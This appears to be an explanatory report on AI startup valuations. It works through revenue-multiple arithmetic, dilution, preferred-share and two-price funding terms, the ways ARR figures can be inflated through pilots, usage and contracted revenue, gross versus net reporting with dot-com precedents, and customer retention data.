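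Private investors have also tended to treat spending as a good sign. Among 502 venture-backed US companies from six industries that listed between 1996 and 2000, those with higher revenue had higher private valuations, as did those that spent more on sales, administration and research. Before listing, these companies had costs of about $1.44 for every $1 of revenue. After they listed, higher costs went with lower valuations. If private investors today still see heavy spending as investment in future growth, losing money to gain revenue may not lower a startup's share price until much later. The sample includes only companies that reached the stock market, however, so it leaves out those that spent heavily and never listed.

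Norwegian data cover ordinary startups as well, because companies there must file accounts. Kisseleva, Mjøs and Robinson (2023), in *Accounting Information in Early-Stage Financing*, found that adding earnings improved the fit of their model of funding and valuation by only about 5%. Another paper using similar records, *On the Importance of Accounting Information in Early-Stage Financing*, reports that the previous year's book equity explained 27 to 34% of the variation in valuations. Book equity combines a company's past earnings with the money shareholders have put in. Some of its explanatory power may therefore come from earlier funding, if companies that had already raised a lot got higher prices in the next round.

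## How is a growth rate turned into a price?

Growth investors usually estimate what a company might be worth in several years and work back to a price today. *When Entry Multiples Don't Matter* (Immerman and George, 2020) describes how a16z does this. In its account, the revenue multiple that founders like to quote is mostly a by-product of the price. Investors settle on the price first, then check whether the multiple looks reasonable against other deals.

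### From growth to a multiple

If a company with $100 million in ARR expects to grow 200% next year, an investor has to guess how quickly growth will slow after that. A simple way is to assume a fixed growth persistence, which is next year's growth rate divided by this year's. With persistence of 0.8, yearly growth is 200%, 160%, 128%, 102% and 82%, and ARR reaches about $6.5 billion after five years.

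The investor also needs an exit multiple, which is how many times ARR a buyer or stock market investors would pay at that point. At 10 times ARR, the company would be worth about $65 billion. An investor who wants a 30% annual return divides this by 1.3 once for each of the five years and gets $17.6 billion, or 176 times today's ARR.

With persistence of 0.5, growth falls to 100% in the second year and 12.5% by the fifth. ARR then reaches only $1.27 billion, and the same steps justify a multiple of 34. For growth g next year, persistence p, exit multiple M and target return r, the formula is:

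Justified multiple = M × (1 + g)(1 + pg)(1 + p²g)(1 + p³g)(1 + p⁴g) ÷ (1 + r)⁵

| Persistence | Growth in year five | ARR after five years | Justified multiple today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | $1.27 billion | 34 |
| 0.6 | 26% | $2.05 billion | 55 |
| 0.7 | 48% | $3.56 billion | 96 |
| 0.8 | 82% | $6.55 billion | 176 |

The four companies report the same ARR and the same forecast for next year, but the last is worth five times as much as the first. A young company hasn't been selling long enough for investors to tell which row it belongs in.

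This uncertainty can raise the price. Suppose an investor thinks persistence of 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely. The average of the two multiples is 105, whereas persistence of 0.65, the midpoint, justifies only 72. The investor can reasonably pay a multiple of 105 because a rise in persistence from 0.65 to 0.8 adds more to the multiple than a fall to 0.5 takes away. But half the time, that price will be three times too high.

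The price an investor can pay also rises more than proportionally with the starting growth rate. Immerman and George compare two companies that each have $20 million in revenue, one growing 50% a year and the other 150%. If both are valued at 10 times revenue after five years, the slower one would be worth about $630 million and the faster one nearly $3.9 billion. An investor who wants 30% a year could therefore pay about 8 times current revenue for the slower company and 52 times for the faster one. Tunguz (2021) made a similar point about listed software companies in *The Missing Insight Around Software Multiples for Valuing Companies*.

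The exit multiple of 10 also depends on a forecast. Immerman and George derive it from a mature company that investors value at 25 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) and that earns 40 cents of EBITDA on each dollar of revenue. If it earns 20 cents instead, the exit multiple is 5 and every multiple in the table halves.

Using an exit multiple of 10 in every row is also too simple, because a buyer would pay a lower multiple for a company growing 12.5% than for one growing 82%. If those multiples were 5 and 20, the justified multiples today would be 17 and 353. Immerman and George test a range of exit multiples for this reason.

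### Dilution and failure

The company will probably issue more shares before the exit, which dilutes the investor's stake. If it sells 10% of itself in each of three more rounds, the investor keeps 73% of the original stake and should pay 73% of the price above. That lowers the multiple from 176 to 129 with persistence of 0.8, and from 34 to 25 with persistence of 0.5.

The company may also fail. A 30% chance that the shares become worthless lowers the multiples further, to 90 and 17. Some investors instead allow for failure by asking for a higher return. A target return of 50% a year lowers the multiple of 129 to 63. An investor who uses both methods in full counts the same risk twice.

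Even if the forecast comes true, the investor may wait a long time for any gain. In another of Immerman and George's examples, a company with $60 million in revenue raises money at $4 billion, or 67 times revenue, and expects revenue of $180 million next year and $400 million the year after. The company needs about 15 months of growth before $4 billion is an ordinary 10 times the coming year's revenue. Growth after that makes the shares worth more. But if growth in the second year is half the forecast 122%, revenue reaches only $290 million, and $4 billion is still almost 14 times that year's revenue.

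### What investors have paid

*AI Harness' ARR Multiples* (Tunguz, 2026) compares three companies that each announced $100 million in ARR within nine months of one another. Harvey and Legora sell AI tools to lawyers, and Sierra sells customer-service agents. Tunguz divides each company's valuation by $100 million and gets 50 for Harvey, 56 for Legora and 100 for Sierra.

Growth doesn't explain the gap, since the fastest grower has one of the lower multiples. That company is probably Legora, which says it went from $1 million to $100 million in under 18 months. Tunguz concludes that investors pay the premium for a company's position in its category.

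Three companies are too few to establish this. Investors may instead expect customer service to become a bigger market than legal work. Decagon, a smaller company that also sells customer-service agents, has a multiple of 129 in the same data. Tunguz treats that figure as an upper limit because it is a January 2026 valuation divided by an ARR estimate from October 2025. Still, if the premium went to the leader of each category, Decagon's multiple should be well below Sierra's.

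The revenue figures are also rough. None of the companies publishes audited accounts, and six of the 15 data points behind Tunguz's charts are outside estimates. Tunguz advises readers to trust the direction of each line more than its level.

The valuations and revenue figures also come from different dates. Harvey raised money at a $5 billion valuation in June 2025 and announced $100 million in ARR six weeks later. Its reported revenue at the time of the raise was roughly $75 million, so investors paid about 67 times revenue. Sierra was valued at $10 billion about two months before its announcement, and its last published revenue figure before that was $26 million at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate in between, it had about $75 million when it raised, and its multiple was around 130. Legora's round and announcement were close together, so its multiple of 56 needs little correction.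 After these corrections, Harvey's multiple rises above Legora's, and Sierra's is still far higher than both.

Investors paid similar multiples in the last software boom. During the pandemic, Retool, which makes tools for software developers, raised money at a valuation of just under $1 billion on annualized revenue of roughly $10 million, as The Information reported in *The 100X Club*. Tunguz says that multiples are back at the levels of 2021, when 100 times ARR was a premium price, but that growth is about three times faster. By Immerman and George's arithmetic, the faster growth would make today's prices much easier to justify, as long as it doesn't also fade faster.

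Multiples have since come down for all three companies. Harvey raised $550 million in September 2026, according to *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legora followed in October, according to *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Sierra announced its round in November in *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (Sierra, 2026). Each company says only that its ARR is "over" a round number, so the new multiples are upper limits.

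| Company | Tunguz's multiple at $100 million | Valuation in late 2026 | ARR in late 2026 | New multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 50 | $15.6 billion | Over $400 million | 39 |
| Legora | 56 | $8.8 billion | Over $200 million | 44 |
| Sierra | 100 | $30 billion | Over $400 million | 75 |

Harvey's new multiple has the same timing problem as its old one. A month before the round closed, the company was in talks at a $15.5 billion valuation on $350 million in annualized revenue, according to *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). That is 44 times revenue, at almost the same price as the closed round.

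Falling multiples are normal for a company that meets its forecasts. In the example with persistence of 0.8, ARR triples in the first year while the company's value rises by the 30% the investor asked for, so the multiple falls from 176 to 76. Harvey's value rose much faster, tripling in about 15 months, which suggests either that the 2025 investors got a bargain or that the 2026 investors are much more optimistic.

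Revenue multiples usually fall as a company's revenue grows, and the largest AI developers have followed this pattern. The Information's *Ranking AI Startups' Valuations* found that OpenAI and Anthropic were valued at lower multiples of revenue than a year earlier, while some AI startups kept high multiples as their revenue rose.

Fast growth can also come with a low multiple. Modal, which rents out computing power for running AI models, raised money in October 2026 at a $15.75 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*). Modal says its business grew more than 15-fold in a year, yet investors paid at most 16 times revenue. The company gets some of its capacity from other cloud providers, so it probably keeps less gross profit from each dollar of revenue than a software company does.

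### Raising money again within months

Modal's October round came five months after it raised money at a $4.65 billion valuation. Investors call these back-to-back rounds. A valuation can rise between them because revenue has grown, investors are paying a higher multiple, or both. Modal's valuation rose 3.4 times while usage tripled, so if revenue grew in line with usage, the multiple rose only slightly. At Harvey, revenue roughly doubled between March and September 2026 and the valuation rose 42%, so the multiple fell by nearly 30%.

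For other companies, public figures aren't enough to make this check. The valuation of OpenEvidence, an AI health care company, rose from $2.5 billion in July 2025 to $6 billion in October, according to Garfinkle. Its revenue would have had to grow 2.4-fold in about three months to keep the multiple constant.

Founders gain from waiting a few months for a higher price. In May, Modal sold about 7.6% of the company for $355 million. In October it raised more than twice as much, $750 million, for about 4.8%. If it had raised all the money in May, the founders and early investors would own less of the company.

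Each round is risky because it sets a higher price that the company must then justify. Jennifer Li, a general partner at a16z, told Garfinkle that these rounds work when the money goes directly into the product or meeting demand, and go wrong when the company turns its attention to fundraising before the business is sound. A company that raises too much may also get used to spending at a rate it can't easily cut. If its valuation then drops, employees' shares lose value and good people may leave.

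### Why a headline valuation can be too high

Preferred shares inflate a post-money valuation, as SoftMet's did. Besides giving investors the right to be paid first in a sale, these shares can guarantee them a return if the company lists on the stock market. In a 2017 working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found such guarantees at 14% of the billion-dollar companies they studied.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company, which gives a headline valuation of $1 billion. Under the contract, the investor's shares must be worth at least $125 million when the company lists. If the company lists at only $500 million, a 10% stake would be worth $50 million. The company then has to give the investor extra shares until the stake reaches 25%, or $125 million, and everyone else's share of the company shrinks from 90% to 75%. The investor makes a profit even though the company is worth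 half the headline figure, so the investor took little risk in agreeing to that figure.

Investors valued the payments company Square at $6 billion, but Gornall and Strebulaev's model put it at $2.2 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2017). Square went public in 2015 at $2.66 billion, not counting the money raised in the offering.

In Gornall and Strebulaev's published study, companies were overvalued by an average of 48%. If Sierra's $30 billion valuation were too high by the same percentage, its multiple would be about 51 instead of 75. The right correction could be much smaller or larger, because Sierra didn't disclose in its announcement what rights its new investors received, and the study covers companies from before the AI boom.

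A company can also raise its headline valuation by selling shares at two prices. The space data center startup Starcloud announced $170 million in funding at a $1.1 billion valuation. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the venture firm Benchmark had been the only buyer in the first part of the round, at a valuation of $250 million. Other investors bought in a few days later at more than four times that valuation. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, cites Carta data showing 20 such deals within six to twelve months, with the pace increasing at the end of 2025.

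When investors buy in at two different prices, the average price can be far below the announced valuation. Suppose a lead investor puts in $20 million at a $200 million valuation, and others add $30 million soon afterwards at $1 billion. Together they have paid $50 million for about 12.7% of the company, an average valuation of about $394 million. The company can still announce that it is worth $1 billion, and dividing that figure by ARR gives a multiple about two and a half times the one investors paid on average.

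Newcomer says prestigious firms get the lower price because of their names. Founders may consider this fair because a well-known investor helps them recruit. The later investors accept the higher price to get into a company that a leading firm has chosen, so they are partly paying for that firm's judgment.

### What today's prices require

To avoid guessing persistence, the pricing model can also be run in reverse, from a company's valuation to the ARR needed to justify it. Under the assumptions above (a 30% return, an exit at 10 times ARR, three more rounds and a 30% chance of failure), Sierra's $30 billion valuation requires about $22 billion in ARR in five years if the company survives. Salesforce, one of the most successful software companies, had $17 billion in revenue about 16 years after it listed. Harvey needs about $11 billion in ARR on the same assumptions.

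Sierra and Harvey each roughly quadrupled their ARR in about a year. If each triples it in the next year, Sierra needs persistence of about 0.77 after that to justify its price, and Harvey needs about 0.66. This small difference explains almost the whole gap between Sierra's multiple of 75 and Harvey's of 39.

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) does a more detailed version of this calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic, using valuations from the first half of 2026 of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Peterson forecasts the cash each company will generate over ten years, adds the value of later cash, and solves for the revenue that makes the total equal the valuation. This method doesn't assume an exit multiple.

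In Peterson's main case, investors want a 15% annual return and cash margins rise from minus 10% to 25% of revenue. To justify their share prices, the two companies would together need $2.79 trillion in annual revenue by the tenth year. If investors accept a 10% return and margins reach 40%, the same share prices require $733 billion, about a quarter as much.

Peterson compares these requirements with an assumed $5 trillion of worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036. OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of that spending in the main case and 15% in the easier one. Peterson also considers income from other sources, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps develop.

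About three quarters of the value in the main case comes from cash earned after the tenth year. Current revenue matters much less. Doubling it would lower the revenue the companies need in year ten by only 2 to 3%, though they could also reach that target with slower growth. OpenAI, for example, would have to grow by about 39% a year instead of 49%.

Preferred terms may inflate these starting valuations too. Peterson adds that some of the investors sell computing services to the companies they fund. These investors can profit from those sales even if their shares do poorly.

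### What a fall in share prices does

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. A fall like this affects startups mainly through the exit multiple, which investors base on the value of listed companies. The justified multiple falls in proportion, so if the exit multiple drops from 10 to 7, the justified multiple drops from 176 to 123 with persistence of 0.8, and from 34 to 24 with persistence of 0.5. The loss is larger if persistence turns out to be 0.7 instead of 0.8, which lowers the justified multiple from 176 to 96.

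An exit multiple of 7 isn't especially pessimistic. Meritech's *The 10x ARR Club* reports that the best listed software companies traded at close to 100 times the coming year's revenue in 2021. After that boom, only about 20% of the nearly 100 companies Meritech tracks traded above 10 times ARR. *AI Valuations May Be Coming Down to Earth*, a later article in The Information, put the average listed software company at seven times the coming year's revenue. Eight prominent AI startups had recently averaged 83 times.

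The exit in the model is five years away, so the fall affects the exit price only if it lasts that long. Weak markets can also delay a listing, which hurts slowing companies most. With persistence of 0.5, ARR grows only about 6% in the sixth year while the investor still wants a 30% return, so a one-year delay lowers today's price by 18%. With persistence of 0.8, ARR grows 66% that year, and the investor gains by waiting.

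Private prices give mixed evidence so far. Sierra's $30 billion valuation, announced in late November, was almost double its value in May (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*). Sierra acknowledged worries about a bubble, but also pointed to an AI lab that had just completed what it called the biggest stock market listing in history. Legora was reportedly seeking more than $10 billion in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation*) but settled for $8.8 billion in October. The lower price could reflect the market or just an ambitious opening request.

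Private valuations can take years to reflect a fall in the stock market, because a startup with enough cash doesn't have to sell shares at a lower price. The financial companies Chime and Klarna reached their highest valuations in 2021, and Garfinkle notes that both were worth much less when they listed in 2025.

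## What is being counted when a company announces its ARR?

If investors value a startup at 50 times its ARR, every extra $1 million founders include adds $50 million to the valuation. No accounting rule defines what counts as ARR, though lying to investors can be fraud. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were reporting recurring revenue that included pilots, one-time deals and contracts that had not yet started.

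A hypothetical company shows how much room founders have in choosing what to count as ARR. It collects $4 million a month from live subscriptions. Last month it also billed a record $2 million for usage and $0.5 million for pilots (short paid trials). Signed contracts that are not yet live are worth another $15 million a year, and price rises written into existing contracts will later add $7 million a year.

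| What the company adds | Calculation | Amount | ARR so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live subscriptions | $4 million × 12 | $48 million | $48 million |
| Usage in a record month | $2 million × 12 | $24 million | $72 million |
| Pilots | $0.5 million × 12 | $6 million | $78 million |
| Signed contracts, not yet live | Yearly value | $15 million | $93 million |
| Future price rises | Yearly value | $7 million | $100 million |

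The company can announce ARR of $48 million, $100 million or several figures in between without inventing any customers. A $5 billion valuation is 50 times ARR on the widest count and 104 times on the narrowest. Tunguz's comparison put Harvey at 50 times ARR and Sierra at 100. Two companies could show a gap that large just because they count ARR differently.

A company's growth rate is also misleading if the company changes how it counts ARR between announcements. Suppose this company announced $40 million a year ago, counting only live subscriptions, and has grown 20% since then by the same count. If it now announces $100 million under a broader definition, it appears to have grown 150%. An investor can avoid this error by asking for both years' figures under the same definition.

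### A record month times twelve

Multiplying one month's revenue by 12 works reasonably well for subscriptions because their revenue usually changes little from month to month. Usage charges can change quickly because they depend on how much customers use the product. If the invented company normally bills $1.2 million a month for usage, $9.6 million of the $24 million in the table comes from picking the best month. Founders also choose when to announce ARR, and they have more reason to do so after a record month than a poor one. Published figures are therefore probably too high on average, even when every calculation is correct.

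Shorter periods are even less reliable. Cluely, which markets its AI assistant as a way to "cheat on everything", claimed in 2025 to have doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, by the finance newsletter writer lesbarclays, recommends using a period of at least a month or a quarter and leaving usage out of ARR.

Usage can easily make up most of the total. The newsletter repeats an example from Nikunj Kothari of FPV Ventures, in which 1,000 customers each pay $20 a month for a subscription and together spend $200,000 a month on usage. Subscriptions bring in $240,000 a year and usage brings in $2.4 million, so the company reports ARR of $2.6 million. An outsider who sees the $20 price may take it for a subscription business, although more than 90% of the revenue comes from usage.

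Services raise ARR in a similar way. Some AI companies send engineers to a customer's offices to install the product and include that work in the contract price. If a $1 million contract includes $300,000 of installation, at most $700,000 of it can recur.

### Pilots and contracts with a way out

A venture capitalist told Garfinkle about a defence startup whose founder claimed $325,000 in ARR. In their second meeting, the investor asked how the startup had won its one big contract and learned that it was a two-week pilot. The founder had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying. If the founder got the $325,000 by annualizing the pilot fee, the customer had paid $12,500.

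Carta's *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* reproduces a list by Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, of what founders may call ARR. According to the list, unpaid pilots and non-binding letters of intent are not revenue, and calling them revenue is lying. Usage is non-recurring revenue. Pilots with a fee that the customer has not yet paid are also non-recurring revenue at best. By these rules, the invented company's ARR is $48 million.

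Contracts with an exit clause are harder to classify. One investor described a contract for $1 million a year that the customer could cancel after three months without giving a reason. The customer has committed to only $250,000, but the startup includes the whole $1 million in what founders call "booked ARR". The newsletter would count only contracts that can't be canceled early, unless the company discloses that it is annualizing monthly ones. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most products that people buy online, since anyone paying $20 a month can leave the next month. A right to cancel matters much less if few customers use it, but a pilot is different because the customer hasn't yet decided to buy.

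### Revenue that has not started

Contracted ARR (CARR) includes signed contracts that haven't gone live yet. This makes sense when a large customer needs months to install a product, because ARR would leave out a sale the company has already made. If 80 to 90% of the signed value becomes ARR, as in the older software business, the invented company's $15 million in signed contracts should add $12 million to $13.5 million to its ARR.

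The method causes trouble when a company skips this deduction or labels the total "ARR". Palazzolo reports in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* that startups have gone further and pitched investors on their sales pipeline, which consists of deals that customers haven't signed.

Some companies also count future price rises in CARR. Scott Stevenson, chief executive of the legal AI startup Spellbook, called CARR "a huge scam" on X in April 2026. In his example, as DigitalToday reports it, a three-year contract costs the customer $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $3 million in the third. The startup collects $1 million a year when it announces $3 million in ARR. The customer can leave after twelve months, before paying either higher price.

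The announced figure is correct only if every customer stays and accepts both increases. Suppose a startup signs ten of these contracts and announces $30 million. It collects $10 million in the first year. If seven customers stay for the second year and five for the third, it collects $14 million and then $15 million, half of what it announced.

Stevenson calculated that a company counting this way could announce about $100 million while its paying customers brought in about $35 million. arnon.dk's *Contracted ARR considered harmful* explains that these numbers come from a model of the company's fifth quarter, not from a real business's accounts. The ratio is a little under three, probably because the first customers have moved to their second-year price by then. As long as the company signs more contracts each quarter, most of its customers are in their first year and the gap stays wide.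 When new sales slow, the company has to collect the higher prices or miss the figure it announced.

Nobody has published data on how many AI companies do this. Stevenson's company sells AI to lawyers and competes for attention with rivals that report higher figures, which gives Stevenson both a reason to complain and a good view of what others do.

### The case for a wider count

A product that charges by usage has no yearly contract to count, so a strict definition of ARR leaves out most of its business. Anthropic is the clearest case because the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its stock market listing gives detailed revenue figures. About 80% of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid by usage, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Tan's rule would exclude all of that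 usage revenue from ARR.

Yet Anthropic's run rate was a good guide to its revenue. Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion a year in May. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports recognized revenue of $11.555 billion for the quarter that included May, or $46.2 billion annualized. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the next quarter's revenue at about $16.9 billion, 44% more than three months at the May run rate. When a company is growing this fast, multiplying the last month's revenue by twelve can underestimate future revenue.

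But customers have promised very little of this revenue in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered. That is less than the revenue it recognized in the second quarter alone. Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and Anthropic has been offering discounts to those that commit to minimum spending over several years. A startup with a few dozen business customers has the same weakness, and each customer that leaves is likely to take a larger share of its revenue.

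The narrowest count may not be the best forecast for the invented company either. Suppose that over the next year its subscriptions hold steady and usage averages $1.2 million a month. Half of its pilot revenue continues, and 85% of the signed contracts go live, on average halfway through the year. Excluding any cancellations, new sales or price rises, its revenue for the year will be about $72 million. The $48 million figure is a third too low, and the $100 million figure is 39% too high.

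Some investors would prefer to drop ARR. Priya Saiprasad of Touring Capital told Garfinkle that the industry should stop using the language of older software companies and agree on new measures. In the meantime, companies should at least report subscription and usage revenue separately.

Founders can also argue, with some justification, that a generous public figure does little harm because investors see the contracts before they pay. The investor in the defence startup found the two-week pilot by asking one ordinary question, and Palazzolo compares investing in AI startups to detective work. But employees, customers and journalists can't ask for the contracts. A new employee who accepts a lower salary in return for shares may be relying on the announced figure alone.

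Even investors see the contracts of only the few companies they formally investigate, and a high ARR can help a startup become one of them. This puts pressure on honest founders, because if investors assume that every announced figure is double the narrow count, they will credit a founder who truthfully reports $48 million with only $24 million. Founders then have to count generously to be judged fairly, much as Spence's applicants have to get an education once employers expect it.

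### Gross and net sales

Companies also have some choice in how they report recognized revenue when they sell something that another company supplies. *Determinants of Revenue Reporting Practices for Internet Firms* (Bowen, Davis and Rajgopal, 2002) gives the example of an online travel agent that sells a $300 airline ticket and keeps a $20 fee. Under the gross method, it reports revenue of $300 and a cost of $280. Under the net method, it reports revenue of $20. Its profit is the same either way, but its revenue is 15 times as high under the gross method.

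The travel site Priceline reported $152 million in revenue for one quarter during the dot-com boom. After paying the airlines, hotels and other suppliers, it kept $18 million. To an investor, Priceline would have looked more than eight times larger by revenue than by the amount it kept.

In October 1999, Lynn Turner, the chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked accounting standard-setters to address whether companies should report gross or net revenue. This issue had the highest priority in the list of 20 problems attached to Turner's letter (Turner 1999, *Letter From the Chief Accountant*), partly because investors relied so heavily on revenue to value internet shares. That December, the SEC issued guidance directing companies to report net revenue if they acted as an agent or broker, without taking on the risks and rewards of owning the goods.

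Another item on the list resembles Stevenson's complaint. Some internet companies gave away a free month or sold six CDs for a penny, recorded the sale at full price and treated the discount as a marketing expense. The SEC staff wanted them to subtract the discount from revenue. A startup that announces its third-year price while customers pay the first-year price does much the same thing, but with a figure that accounting rules don't cover.

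Groupon sold vouchers for restaurants and other local businesses and passed roughly half of the money on to them. When it first filed to list its shares in 2011, it reported the full price of each voucher as revenue. After an SEC review, it switched to the net method that September, counting only the share it kept, and its 2010 revenue fell from $713 million to $313 million. Its losses did not change, and its growth hardly did, because it restated 2009 in the same way. Revenue rose about 22-fold in 2010 under the net method and 23-fold under the gross method. The restatement mainly affected the multiple investors were paying, since 10 times the original revenue was almost 23 times the restated figure.

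OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar dispute in 2026. Both sell their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. When a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends largely on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business model can record revenue differently without either necessarily being wrong.

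In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in a memo that Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion was about $8 billion too high. Gizmodo pointed out that this correction would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI, which had about $24 billion. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net revenue would lower the total by only 6 to 10%, which would have left Anthropic with at least $27 billion, still ahead of OpenAI. Both sources may have an interest in the answer.

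By September, the accounting method no longer affected which company ranked higher. Anthropic expected its run rate to exceed $65 billion, and OpenAI expected to pass $40 billion. If Dresser's correction were right and still applied in the same proportion, Anthropic's figure would be about $48 billion, still more than OpenAI's. Anthropic's October prospectus kept the gross method.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's run rate would survive an audit by a major accounting firm. That now looks too harsh for Anthropic, because its May figure closely matched its recognized revenue.

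The difference can be much larger for a startup that resells access to someone else's model. Suppose the invented company buys all the computing behind its usage charges from a model developer and resells it at a 20% markup. Of the $24 million in annualized usage, $20 million goes to the developer and the startup keeps $4 million. If the startup builds its own product around the model, it can probably justify reporting the full $24 million. An investor then has to look at gross margin to see the $20 million cost.

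### Which dot-com companies stretched their revenue?

Bowen and colleagues read the 1999 annual reports of 272 listed internet companies to find patterns in which ones used two aggressive methods of reporting revenue. One was grossed-up revenue, their term for gross reporting where the nature of the sale called for net. The other was barter, in which two websites exchange advertising space and each records the value of the adverts as revenue. No cash changes hands, and each company also records an equal expense, so its profit stays the same.

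Among companies that could use either method, each extra dollar of quarterly revenue was associated with about $70 of stock-market value, or $17.50 per dollar of annualized revenue, after accounting for differences in earnings, assets and book value. The link was weaker but still present for companies that made losses. This correlation doesn't show that a company could raise its share price by the same amount by changing its accounting.

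Only 52 of the 272 companies had an opportunity to gross up their sales, and 38 of them did. A partly overlapping group of 125 could have reported barter revenue, and 50 disclosed that they did. The true number could be higher, because 69 of the 125 didn't say how they treated barter. The practices were therefore less common than press coverage suggested, except among companies selling to consumers.

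Companies were more likely to report both kinds of revenue if they were using up their cash faster or attracted more discussion on the message boards of Motley Fool, a website for individual investors. Companies that listed with a leading investment bank were less likely to gross up their sales, perhaps because the banks had reputations to protect. Heavy use of employee stock options did not reliably predict either practice once the researchers took the other factors into account.

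These results are suggestive but not strong. The final tests used 112 companies for barter and 47 for grossed-up sales, and allowed a 10% risk of a false positive because the samples were so small. The link with cash use barely met that standard in both tests.

If the pattern also holds for AI startups, the companies that most need the next round would be the most likely to stretch their ARR, so a very generous definition is itself a mild warning sign. Venture investors are better placed to check the figure than the people on Motley Fool's message boards were, so the effect on prices could be smaller.

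Many AI startups sell to one another, so they can engage in a modern form of barter. If two of them each buy a $1 million subscription from the other, both report $1 million more in ARR, but neither has any more cash. Dot-com companies could do the same by paying each other equal sums for adverts, which made the exchange look like two ordinary sales. An investor can detect these swaps by comparing a startup's lists of customers and suppliers.

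*The Value Relevance of Revenue for Internet Firms* (Davis, 2002) found that share prices moved with revenue announcements over three days, and that revenue gave investors information beyond earnings. Among companies that reported grossed-up or barter revenue, the market put more value on revenue when more individual investors followed the company. After the crash of April 2000, the link between revenue and market value weakened for these companies.

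One explanation is that investors accepted the figures while prices were rising and looked at them more carefully after the crash. But most companies that used these methods sold to consumers, and the crash may have made investors doubt those businesses for other reasons. Many of these companies had disclosed their accounting policies in annual reports before the crash, whereas private AI startups don't have to publish how they calculate ARR.

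## Do the customers stay?

Even the strictest definition of ARR assumes that current subscribers will renew. When subscribers leave, the company has to replace their revenue before it can grow. Suppose a startup has $100 million in ARR and wants $300 million a year later. If its gross revenue retention (GRR) is 40%, $40 million of the original revenue is left, so it needs $260 million in new sales, including any extra spending by existing customers. With GRR of 85%, it needs $215 million.

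When both companies triple their ARR, the one with 40% retention loses four times as much revenue as the one with 85%, but it has to sell only 21% more. New sales are large enough to hide the losses. The difference in required sales grows when growth slows. Going from $300 million to $360 million takes $240 million in new sales at 40% retention and $105 million at 85%. Staying at $300 million takes $180 million at 40% and $45 million at 85%.

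Retention also limits how large a company can get. If a company adds the same amount of new sales every year, its ARR approaches that amount divided by the share of revenue it loses each year. With $260 million in new sales a year, the limit is about $433 million at 40% retention and $1.7 billion at 85%. A company with either retention rate can still reach $100 million quickly.

### How much revenue AI companies keep

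In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar measured retention in 2025 with data from ChartMogul, whose software tracks companies' subscription revenue. Poyar used AI to sort about 3,500 software companies based on their websites' descriptions. Roughly 2,700 sold to businesses, 600 sold to consumers, and 200 were "AI-native" companies that sold to either or both. The retention figures cover only companies with at least $250,000 in ARR, because very young companies have few customers due for renewal.

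The median AI-native company had gross revenue retention (GRR) of 40% and net revenue retention (NRR) of 48%. Median NRR was 82% for business software and 49% for consumer software. Measured by NRR, AI companies as a group keep revenue about as well as consumer software companies do, although investors often value them like business software companies.

The results vary widely with price.

| Monthly price of the AI product | GRR | NRR | Compared with other software |
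|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 23% | 32% | About 20 points worse |
| $50 to $249 | 45% | 61% | About 15 points worse than business software |
| Over $250 | 70% | 85% | About the same as business software |

Cheap products generally lose customers quickly, but cheap AI products lose them faster than other software at the same price. Poyar suggests this is partly because AI companies start charging sooner. A traditional software company can afford to let people use a free version for months, so those who eventually pay already know they want it. Each use of an AI product costs the seller money, so the seller asks for payment almost immediately. Many buyers are still trying the product out when they pay, and if they give up, the company loses revenue, whereas a traditional software company would have lost only a free user.

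Poyar therefore proposes counting revenue as serious only once a customer has paid at least $250. A subscriber who pays $20 a month has paid $240 after a year, so by this test a company that reached $100 million in twelve months on such subscriptions would have no serious revenue yet.

Poyar told readers of the newsletter Growth Unhinged that the study's retention figures average the latest three months and scale the result up to a year. This keeps the figures current, but they don't follow customers for a full year and are sensitive to how long customers have been paying. For example, a cohort might pay $100 a month at the start, $60 in month three and $57 in month twelve. It would keep 57% of its monthly revenue over the year, but scaling up its first three months would give 13%, and scaling up its last nine would give 93%.

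A growing company has both new and longer-standing customers, so its annualized retention depends partly on how many joined recently. Many AI companies were growing fast in 2025, which probably pushed their median retention below a typical cohort's one-year retention.

This may also help explain why retention improved so quickly. Median GRR at AI-native companies rose from 27% in January to 40% in September, so the monthly loss fell from about 10% of revenue to about 7%. Poyar suspects many of the curious early buyers had left by then and the remaining customers were more committed. If so, retention could have risen without any product getting better.

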